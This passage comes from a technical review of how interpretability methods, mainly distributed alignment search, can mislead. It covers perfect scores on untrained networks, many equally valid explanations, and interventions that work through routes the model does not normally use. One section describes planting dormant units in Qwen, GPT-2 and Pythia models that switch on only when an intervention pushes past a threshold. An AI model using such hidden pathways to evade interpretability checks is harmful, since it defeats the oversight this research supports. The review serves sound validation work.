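The interventions are also limited to values that arise from real inputs or earlier swaps, which are the values researchers use in practice. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, ignoring rounding. The third assumption can fail in principle, because some language models may have tokens they can never rank first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare.

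The adding network shows why the theorem holds. Each input has its own activation, so a complicated enough map can turn each activation into two new coordinates that each encode the entire input. One coordinate is assigned to S and the other is the spare. Before any swap, the base has the coordinates (code for 1, 2, 3; code for 1, 2, 3), and the source has (code for 4, 7, 9; code for 4, 7, 9).

Swapping the first coordinate gives (code for 4, 7, 9; code for 1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces that combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network answer 14. Translating the combination into such an activation makes the swap give the predicted answer. There are always enough of these activations for every swap, because small changes to an activation don't change the top answer and the swaps are countable.

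The network never had to compute a + b. One could build another map for the rival algorithm, which adds b + c first. Swapping b + c from the source into the base should give 1 + 16 = 17, so this map sends the mixed combination to an activation that makes the network output 17. Both algorithms then have an IIA of 100%, because each map contains a lookup table of its own algorithm's answers.

The theorem proves only that such maps exist. They may not be learnable from a limited number of examples, and a learned map may fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the constructed map as an extreme form of overfitting.

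### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether such maps can be learned. They compared three kinds: no change of axes, so that each variable has to be a set of neurons; an orthogonal matrix, as in ordinary DAS; and a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated non-linear maps.

The first task was a version of the equality problem, with four numbers in place of each binary input and a small network with three hidden layers. One candidate algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them, and the other computes only the left equality as a separate step. With linear maps, IIA for both algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. A researcher could have taken this as evidence about where the network stores these variables. With the non-linear map, however, IIA was close to perfect in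 every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% even on networks with random weights.

A third algorithm, which stores the first input and then computes the answer in one step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist for it too. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but with 1.28 million swaps it did not exceed 55% even on its training data. They also checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activation. The perfect map probably exists but was too complicated for the reversible network to represent, so a failed search is also weak evidence about the network under study.

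They then used the Mary and John task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name in the opening list. The 410-million-parameter model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer non-linear map reached almost perfect IIA on it before training began and at every stage of training. The same kind of map scored 100% on the two smallest models before training and somewhat lower afterward, although these models never learn the task.

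An untrained model has no procedure for finding the indirect object, but it keeps enough information about the prompt for a flexible map to compute the answer, and the researchers trained the map on a million example swaps. These cases go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. However, when the researchers repeated the comparison on five 410-million-parameter models that differed only in their random starting point, they failed to find a good map for one, possibly because they did not tune the training.

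The most useful experiment involved networks for which the researchers knew more about the mechanism. Take three facts, A, B and C, each of which says whether a pair of inputs is equal. Because of the distributive law, these two algorithms always give the same answer:

- compute "A and B" and "B and C", then join them with "or";
- compute B and "A or C", then join them with "and".

Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in the second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's variables there. They then tested both algorithms on each kind of network.

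| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | About 100% | About 100% |
| First | Second | About 75% | Nearly the same as for the first |
| Second | Second | About 100% | About 100% |
| Second | First | About 65% | About 100% |

The linear map gave the right algorithm the higher score in both cases, while the non-linear map gave the two algorithms almost the same score. The linear scores for the wrong algorithm should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, which is what ignoring every swap would score. An IIA of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the algorithm is mostly right, though a researcher who had tested only the wrong algorithm might have reported it as partial support.

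### Restricting the map

Philosophers had a similar problem when they asked what makes a physical system, such as a brain, implement a computation. An early view required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states that preserved the steps between them. Critics used "triviality arguments" to claim that such mappings are far too easy to find. David Chalmers proposed that the system must also have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Geiger and colleagues think causal abstraction is the right way to make this precise, but note that it does not settle which mappings to allow, and that a loose rule would permit too many claims about what a system represents.

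Their example shows that a simple change of variables can make a circuit match a different algorithm. Imagine a circuit for the equality problem that stores whether the left pair is equal and whether the final answer is true, but has no variable for the right pair. The final answer is true exactly when the pairs are both equal or both unequal, so one can define "the right pair is equal" as "the left-pair variable and the final answer have the same value". This definition turns the circuit into the algorithm that computes both equalities separately, and the two descriptions give the same result for every corresponding intervention.

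Researchers usually restrict the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. On the Mary and John task, the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own ability as the model learned, which makes the linear result look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot support this impression with a formal argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

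It would also be circular to use a test that assumes linear features as evidence that features are linear. Sutter and colleagues list studies that suggest some are not, including work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. DAS can still handle a circle, because a flat two-dimensional subspace can contain it and DAS can swap both dimensions at once. A variable that no small flat subspace isolates would be harder for DAS to handle.

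Researchers who used probes also argued about how powerful a probe to allow, and Sutter and colleagues say that argument was never settled. Some of their methods also apply to causal abstraction. Arora and colleagues (2024), for example, adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to measure how much of a score comes from the map's ability to memorise.

Theories of the subject matter could provide a different restriction. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper, proposes using linguistics to rule out maps in advance, with case studies from phonology (the sound systems of languages) and morphology (the structure of words). As an illustration, "b" differs from "p" in the same way that "d" differs from "t", since the vocal cords vibrate for the first sound in each pair. A researcher could require that a single voicing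 variable account for both pairs, and reject any map that needs a separate rule for each. The constraint has the advantage of existing before anyone looks at the network. However, the approach only helps where a detailed theory exists, and there is no comparable theory of, say, what makes a model refuse a request. A network could also solve a language task in a way that doesn't match linguistic theory.

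### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs that were not used to build it. In the main Mary and John experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with no names shared between the training and test sentences. The non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained model but still scored 100% on the trained one, where the linear map also scored fairly high.

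This is the best practical reply to the theorem so far, because a simple change to the test distinguished a model that can do the task from one that cannot. Geiger and colleagues make a similar argument on philosophical grounds, that questions about implementation and representation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

But the kind of new input matters a great deal. In the experiments on small networks, the test inputs were new random numbers from the same distribution as the training numbers, so a map that had learned the general pattern could handle them. The non-linear map still matched both distributive-law algorithms almost perfectly. Testing on new names showed that the map depended on something in the trained model. That test did not compare two rival algorithms for the model, so it does not show that only one would have passed.

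One can also accept the result and claim less. A high IIA with a linear map supports the claim that, on inputs like these, swapping this subspace changes the answers as the algorithm predicts. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. Méloux and colleagues describe how Wu and others took this position when critics raised the problem of subspaces that work by unusual routes. Wu and others replied, in part, that an explanation found by DAS still predicts behaviour and lets people manipulate it.

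### How many explanations pass

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. Méloux and colleagues trained no maps and still found many in the exhaustive search of toy networks described at the start of this report. They searched in two directions, which correspond to the two main ways of working in the field.

In the first approach, a researcher finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues went through each perfect circuit for XOR layer by layer. Once they had assigned 0s and 1s to a neuron's inputs, they listed every logic gate that the neuron's values for each input combination could represent. When several gates fitted, they followed each one separately. They did not count interpretations that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, or consider gates spread over several neurons, so a fuller search would have found more interpretations.

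In the second direction, a researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as DAS does. They tested two algorithms for XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

For the input A = 1, B = 0, the first algorithm computes an "or" that is true and an "and" that is false. The second algorithm computes two terms, one for each way that exactly one input can be true. Both had perfect IIA in the same network, and they are only two of the 56 ways to compute XOR using formulas with at most three levels of gates.

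The median number of these mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and larger networks also had more circuit readings. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training on several logic gates at once helped only up to four gates, after which the changes were not statistically significant.

Nobody can search a large network this way, but Méloux and colleagues found a partial substitute. They trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by several layers of only three. The small final part had 3,209 circuits that reproduced its behaviour. Any working circuit in the first part can continue through any of these, so if the whole network has a working circuit, it has at least 3,209. The example shows that size alone does not remove the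 problem. The case is somewhat artificial, because the researchers put the tiny layers at the end so that they could search them.

### Does there need to be only one?

Méloux and colleagues allow for more than one explanation of a network. If an explanation is a tool for predicting or controlling the network, several may be equally good. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

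The comparison with physics is less reassuring when the explanations disagree about untested cases. The two XOR algorithms agree on all four possible inputs, but if someone later retrains the network or damages part of it, one algorithm may still predict its behaviour while the other fails. The original tests give no reason to prefer either. A unique explanation therefore matters more to someone who wants to know whether a safety behaviour will survive new conditions than to someone who only wants to change the output now.

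Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that a quite different explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter tests that account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They also favour checking each explanation against several criteria instead of one. They leave open whether a unique explanation is achievable, since the conditions that would guarantee one may be unrealistic.

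### The analyst's choice of variables

All of these tests start with variables that a person chose. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay from the Communication & Intelligence newsletter, argues that no formal method can supply or validate that choice. In an example it takes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change and over what period, because each version is a different causal question. Similarly, whether an attention head causes a model to be truthful depends on what counts as truthful. On this view, even the linearity restriction in DAS is a modelling choice that a person has to judge by looking at examples.

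The essay's remedy is to make the judgement reproducible. Researchers would define each variable in ordinary language, use a language model to decide whether a text has the property, and have people check a sample of its decisions. They would publish the labelling procedure with the code. A reader who disagreed could look at a hundred examples and propose a better definition.

This would help most with loose concepts such as helpfulness, where two teams may use the same word for different things. It would help little with the adding network, where everyone agrees on what a + b is and the difficulty is finding out whether the network computes it. Labels on texts cannot settle that, because they describe the inputs and outputs, not the activations in between. The word "subjective" is also stronger than the argument requires. People choose which algorithms to test, but once they have fixed the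 variables, the kind of map and the set of inputs, the network's outputs after each swap are the same for everyone, and those outputs can prove the algorithm wrong.

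## Interventions that get the right answer by a route the model does not use

DAS trains a subspace until swapping it gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts. A high score on new pairs shows that the swap works, but it may work by a route the model never uses on ordinary inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden neurons.

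### A direction made of two parts that do nothing alone

The network takes a number x and outputs the same number. Its hidden neurons and its output are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it is zero on every input but would change the output if an intervention made it nonzero.

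Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5), and the network outputs 5. Copying h₁ doesn't change the output, and neither does copying h₂, which is 0 for both inputs.

Now take the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. To patch along one direction, the experimenter moves the base activation along v until its projection on v matches the source's:

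patched h = base h + (v · source h − v · base h) v

Here that gives (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works as well as copying h₃, even though h₃ keeps its old value. The difference in h₁ sets how far the patch moves along v. Any movement along v also changes h₂, in this case to a value that no pair of ordinary inputs would give it.

MLP layers in real models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps the activations of 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on what the layer writes to the residual stream.

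### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a route in the Mary and John task, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position the name movers in layers 9 and 10 should avoid. The researchers used DAS to search for a single direction carrying this signal at the last token, once among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP layer.

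A successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction of 100% means the model has no preference between the names, and a negative number means the patch increased the preference for the right name.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
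| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Copying activations along the learned direction in the MLP neurons removed almost half of the logit difference, but copying all 3,072 neurons slightly helped the right answer. Most of the effect vanished without the disconnected part of the direction, which does not affect the layer's output. The test prompts used new names and sentence templates, so distributed alignment search (DAS) had not just memorised its training examples. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

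The residual-stream direction held up much better. (Its "disconnected" part is only approximate, because it contains whatever the three name movers do not use when deciding where to attend.) Makelov and colleagues also confirmed that the S-Inhibition heads write to this direction. They conclude that DAS can find real features, and propose several checks:

- patch the direction again without its disconnected part;
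- compare how much the two parts vary between inputs, since a dormant part should hardly vary;
- patch the whole component;
- find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

They recommend running DAS on the residual stream because every update at a token position passes through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP layer by staying in the stream.

The same pattern appeared in factual recall. Intervening along learned directions could make a model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of each direction was removed, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. In middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a popular method for editing facts is nearly equivalent to intervening along one such direction. This may explain an earlier finding that the method works even in layers that do not seem to store the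 fact.

Makelov and colleagues tested only these two settings, but they expect the problem in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. Such a layer receives the message through the residual stream, so some direction among its neurons will vary with the message even if the layer does nothing with it. Another direction can write the same message back to the stream, because the layer can write in any direction. DAS only has to combine these two directions. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

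### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the test and the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, is an author of both the reply and the conference version it concerns.)

They start with the three-neuron network, where everyone agrees that h₃ is the right place to intervene. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and it too has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising h₃ by 0.8 and lowering h₂ by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

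That figure depends on using the remainder at its reduced length. If we first rescale the remainder to length one, the patch gives 5 again, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse. The suspicious direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and both remainders point that way. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction keeps 40% of its effect and the correct one keeps 20%. The test therefore cannot identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer outputs 768 numbers and the remainders of two directions can differ.

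Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that nothing prevents activations from varying across inputs along directions that the next layer ignores. A good representation will usually overlap with those directions, and the same is true when whole neurons are patched. On this view, a large disconnected part is not evidence that an explanation is false.

The network may also have more than one correct description. Writing x as x − x + x copies the input in two ways, and Wu and colleagues show that the three-neuron network fits this pattern. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the suspicious direction look like the faithful one, but reply that in a real model the equivalent rotation would mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which seem to have different functions.

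In their reply, Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on Alpaca, they had seen interchange intervention accuracies of around 85%, even in demanding tests. Makelov and colleagues had defended using logit differences because several components can contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it never changes the answer alone. The low accuracy is also specific to the names task, since patching the directions for factual recall did change the answer.

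Wu and colleagues would regard such an effect, if established in a real model, as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The MLP layer might contain two subspaces that both carry the name signal but normally cancel, and patching one would reveal the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept that this fits their data but find it unlikely. The effect also appears with random weights, so it does not depend on what the layer has learned, and it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating components contained strong signals that cancelled almost exactly.

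Given the reply, the disconnected part is weak evidence by itself. But the 46.7% for one direction still conflicts with the −8% for the whole layer, and any account of the layer's role has to explain the difference.

### Leaving the natural distribution

The patch in the three-neuron network sets h₂ to 2, although h₂ is zero on every input. This takes the activation outside the natural distribution, meaning the activations the network produces on ordinary inputs without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how readily interventions do this and when it matters.

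Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the region that natural activations occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and an experimenter takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). Both points are on the edge of the disc, but the result, (1, 1), is outside it, 1.41 from the centre.

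They then tested three methods used on language models: patching along the mean difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. In all three, the changed activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other. The measurements show that the problem affects very different methods, but they don't show what share of published interventions led to a wrong conclusion because of it.

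Many departures are harmless. If an activation moves in a direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, everything that depends on that matrix's output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer, or if it changes behaviour in ways that the test does not cover. In the three-neuron example, moving h₁ to 3 is harmless, but moving h₂ to 2 produces the answer.

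Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. A change that does not affect the final output could still alter the layers in between, which would matter if the claim is about one of those layers. Someone who only wants to control the output may not mind if the intervention works through a hidden pathway.

Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a term to the DAS training loss that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In the Alpaca setting, the term reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering accuracy. A version applied only to the directions that affect behaviour improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. Neither version distinguishes harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

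### Planting false routes on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches worked by a route the model does not use. In a preprint, Liu and Chen created cases where the answer is known by planting such routes in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, and two Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to an MLP layer after the intervention site, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than u · x ever gets on the benchmark prompts. The unit is therefore off on every one of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold switches it on, and many of the units then push the model towards one of the two answers.

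Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and varied where their output went:

| Where the planted units send their output | What is unusual when they switch on |
|---|---|
| Directly to the residual stream | New units that are normally silent become active |
| One existing neuron | That neuron leaves its natural range |
| 64 existing neurons | Neurons leave their natural ranges |
| 128 existing neurons, each clipped to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

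In the benchmark's two tasks, the model must choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state patches, mean differences of various strengths, and several versions of DAS. After each intervention, they switched off the planted units. If the intervention had produced the expected answer and switching off the units flipped it, the intervention had succeeded by the wrong route.

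In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded by the wrong route. They tried both the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the local surface on which natural activations lie. Neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62 on either task, where 0.5 is chance. On the gender task, the AUROCs were between 0.21 and 0.46, because the wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successes did.

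Distance is a poor guide to harm because it counts movement in directions that don't affect later computation, and because a small movement past one threshold can switch on a pathway. In a separate toy network, distance cutoffs strict enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the intervention site:

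1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference.
3. Run it again, but clamp every later neuron to its normal range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, as a fraction of a typical natural logit difference.

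As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is typically 5 and a patch produces a difference of 4. If clamping reduces that to 1, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so much of the decision depended on abnormal activity. If clamping reduces it only to 3.8, the score is (4 − 3.8)/5 = 0.04.

The test identified wrong-route successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. Liu and Chen acknowledge that the result for new silent units means little, because clamping a normally silent unit to its range switches it off, and they defined wrong-route successes by switching these units off.

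The pathway that keeps every neuron within its range is the hard case, because the clamp has nothing abnormal to remove. AUROCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Liu and Chen then tried moving each layer's activity towards similar natural activity before clamping, which can remove unusual combinations. This raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. It did not work on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57).

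Optimisation makes the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways of the first three kinds, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task got most of their effect from the planted units. They also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions of variation or the direction that ordinary DAS had found. It still often succeeded, mostly through the planted pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of ordinary DAS's successes that relied mostly on planted units from nearly all to under 5%, but it did not fix the restricted version.

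The results were more reassuring in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The exception among unmodified models was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of restricted DAS's successes at the final token on the "is" or "are" task depended on such neurons. These are only candidates for wrong-route successes, because no one planted a pathway in that model to confirm the diagnosis. Restricted DAS is also a stress test that researchers would not normally use to locate a feature.

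### How a part can do more than the whole

Another oddity in the table of GPT-2 results above is that the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues considered faithful, reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the entire residual stream reduced it by only 123.6%. The preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that such results are common and explains them.

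Whole-state patching is the baseline for the effect of every learned intervention. It copies the entire activation at the same place and involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient, which says how fast the score changes as the activation moves in each direction. For small changes,

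effect of the whole state = w · Δ

effect of patching along d = (d · Δ)(d · w)

Here d is a unit vector, d · Δ is how far the patch moves the activation along d, and d · w is how much the score changes per unit of movement. If we split the activation into orthogonal directions, the effects of patching each one add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions is negative.

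In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-dimensional example, the input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0). The score depends equally on both coordinates in one case, w = (1, 1), and only on the second in the other, w = (0, 1).

| What is patched | Effect when w = (1, 1) | Effect when w = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 1 | 0 |
| The direction of the change, (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| The direction halfway between Δ and w | 1.207 | 0.5 |
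| The direction at right angles to that | −0.207 | −0.5 |

With w = (1, 1), patching along the halfway direction moves the activation by (0.8536, 0.3536) and raises the score by the sum of these, 1.207. The input never changes the second coordinate, so the 0.3536 change in it comes entirely from the choice of direction. The remaining part of the patch would move that coordinate back by the same amount. So the direction with the largest effect differs from (1, 0), the direction that best isolates the variable.

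With w = (0, 1), the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant, as in the three-neuron network. Copying the whole state does nothing, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. The illusion and the inflated effects thus have the same geometry and differ in the angle θ between Δ and w. When all pairs share one such angle, the best direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

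which gives 1.207 for 45°. At the last activation before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers. The formula then allows a learned direction about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

### Changing only the training objective

DAS tends to find these directions because its standard loss keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more likely, even after the patch has moved the output as far as replacing the whole prompt would. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, trains one-dimensional DAS with this loss.

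Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation at the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has the same effect as replacing the input. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With the standard loss, the effect of DAS exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations, and each model's median ratio of the two effects was between 1.64 and 3.00. They then started from the same initial directions but used a squared-error loss that penalises any departure from the whole-state effect. The learned effect was typically within about 3% of the whole-state effect.

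A similar pattern appeared in six smaller models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-state effect at each place. The excess remained when they trained it to match the effect of replacing the whole input, because patching a single position in the middle of the network normally produces only part of that effect.

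Directions chosen without looking at the output did much better. Outside the Mary and John task, the mean difference between two classes had about 88% of the whole-state effect overall. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patching results with a related argument. It chooses subspaces that share as little information with each other as possible, rather than those with the largest effect, and patches them in the residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz's results support the choice of objective more than the choice of location, since the inflated effects they found were also in the residual stream.

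Much of the excess depends on attention. A learned direction can make the final position attend more to the patched position, even when copying the whole state would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the total excess fell by 58%, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect.

### The CausalGym ranking

These results change how to interpret CausalGym, Arora and colleagues' benchmark of methods for finding linguistic features on 29 tasks. DAS performed best, and they wrote that it consistently found the features with the largest causal effect. But they also reported whole-state patching as a baseline, and the median ratio of DAS's score to that baseline was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size.

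Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which affected 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600 cases. Correcting the code raised several of the other methods to about the level of whole-state patching on the affected tasks, but DAS still beat whole-state patching on all of them at the five model sizes that Tanyel and Ayvaz reran.

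DAS's lead over whole-state patching came from moving the output further than the network does, not from finding better places to intervene. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by rebuilding the comparison in six models and measuring whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best places.

Some of the benchmark's findings hold up. Arora and colleagues had traced how a model handles words such as "ever", which normally need a word like "no" earlier in the sentence, and the path they described matches the places where whole-state patching has its largest effects. The result for a published sentiment direction is less clear. It scored 109.8% on a scale where whole-state patching scores 100%, but a rerun gave 114.7% with an uncertainty interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original excess over 100% could be due to chance.

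### A check to report with every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Report the learned effect divided by the whole-state effect. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as stronger evidence about that place.
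3. If whole-state patching shows no positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch at each step with attention held fixed. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three rows use a film review that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and continues to a conclusion. The last row uses a different sentence ending "and I felt very". An effect of 1 equals the effect of replacing the whole input.

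| Place | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 |

The network itself produces only about a tenth of the total effect at "cherished" in layer 10, and the rest of the learned effect disappears when attention cannot change. Without the whole-state column, "cherished" at that layer would look like one of the most important places in the sentence.

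The check measures the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it and still be wrong. In the three-neuron network, patching the suspicious direction moves the output from 1 to 5, exactly as copying the whole state does, so the ratio is one. Only a check on how the direction works would give reason to doubt it. Whole-state patching can also miss a real contribution when the model has the same information elsewhere. The first step reduces this problem by allowing a second part of the sentence to be patched, but it would miss a mechanism spread over three or more parts.

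### How common the problem is in real models

According to all of these studies, getting the right output after an intervention does not establish which route produced it. Training an intervention to produce that output makes it more likely to work through a route the model does not normally use, and distance from natural activations does not reliably show when this has happened. Even Wu and colleagues, who reject the word "illusion", accept that patching one direction can have effects that patching the whole component does not.

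Estimates of how often this misleads researchers differ much more. Makelov and colleagues expect directions that could mislead in this way in most MLP layers between communicating components, while Liu and Chen found almost no suspicious successes in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. Both could be right, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as safer, rather than MLP neurons. Liu and Chen also tested for later neurons with activations outside their normal ranges. That test may miss the MLP direction in the Mary and John task, which writes a signal that the name movers normally receive from elsewhere and so may leave later activity looking normal.

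The figures from Tanyel and Ayvaz count cases where a learned direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching, so they don't necessarily show that this problem is much more widespread. In those cases the direction exaggerates an effect, but the network may well produce part of that effect at the same place. A stronger warning sign is a learned direction that has an effect where whole-state patching has none, which they found at 4,300 of the 18,221 places. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, though one in ten exceeded 43%. They depended mainly on changes in attention, which Liu and Chen's clamp on MLP neurons does not directly test.

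Larger and newer models are mostly untested. The detailed maps inside the network cover models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and a few cover models of 7 to 9 billion. None of these models had the further tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The one high rate in Liu and Chen's study came from the most recent of their four models, but only on one task and with one unusual method.

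Researchers also don't know whether ordinary inputs can activate these routes. If some can, the routes are part of what the model may do, as Wu and colleagues suggest, and researchers would want to know about them. Otherwise, the routes are artifacts of the intervention. The difference matters for removing harmful behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that an edit trained to suppress such behaviour might do so through a route the model does not use for it, and leave the model's own route intact.

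## Random-model controls and statistical uncertainty

A null model is a network or circuit known to lack the claimed mechanism. The researcher runs the whole analysis on both the null model and the real network, and if the null model scores about as well, the real network's score is not evidence for the mechanism. Using null models, Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a strong effect even after replacing a layer's weights with random numbers, and Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm almost perfectly to a model that had not yet been trained.

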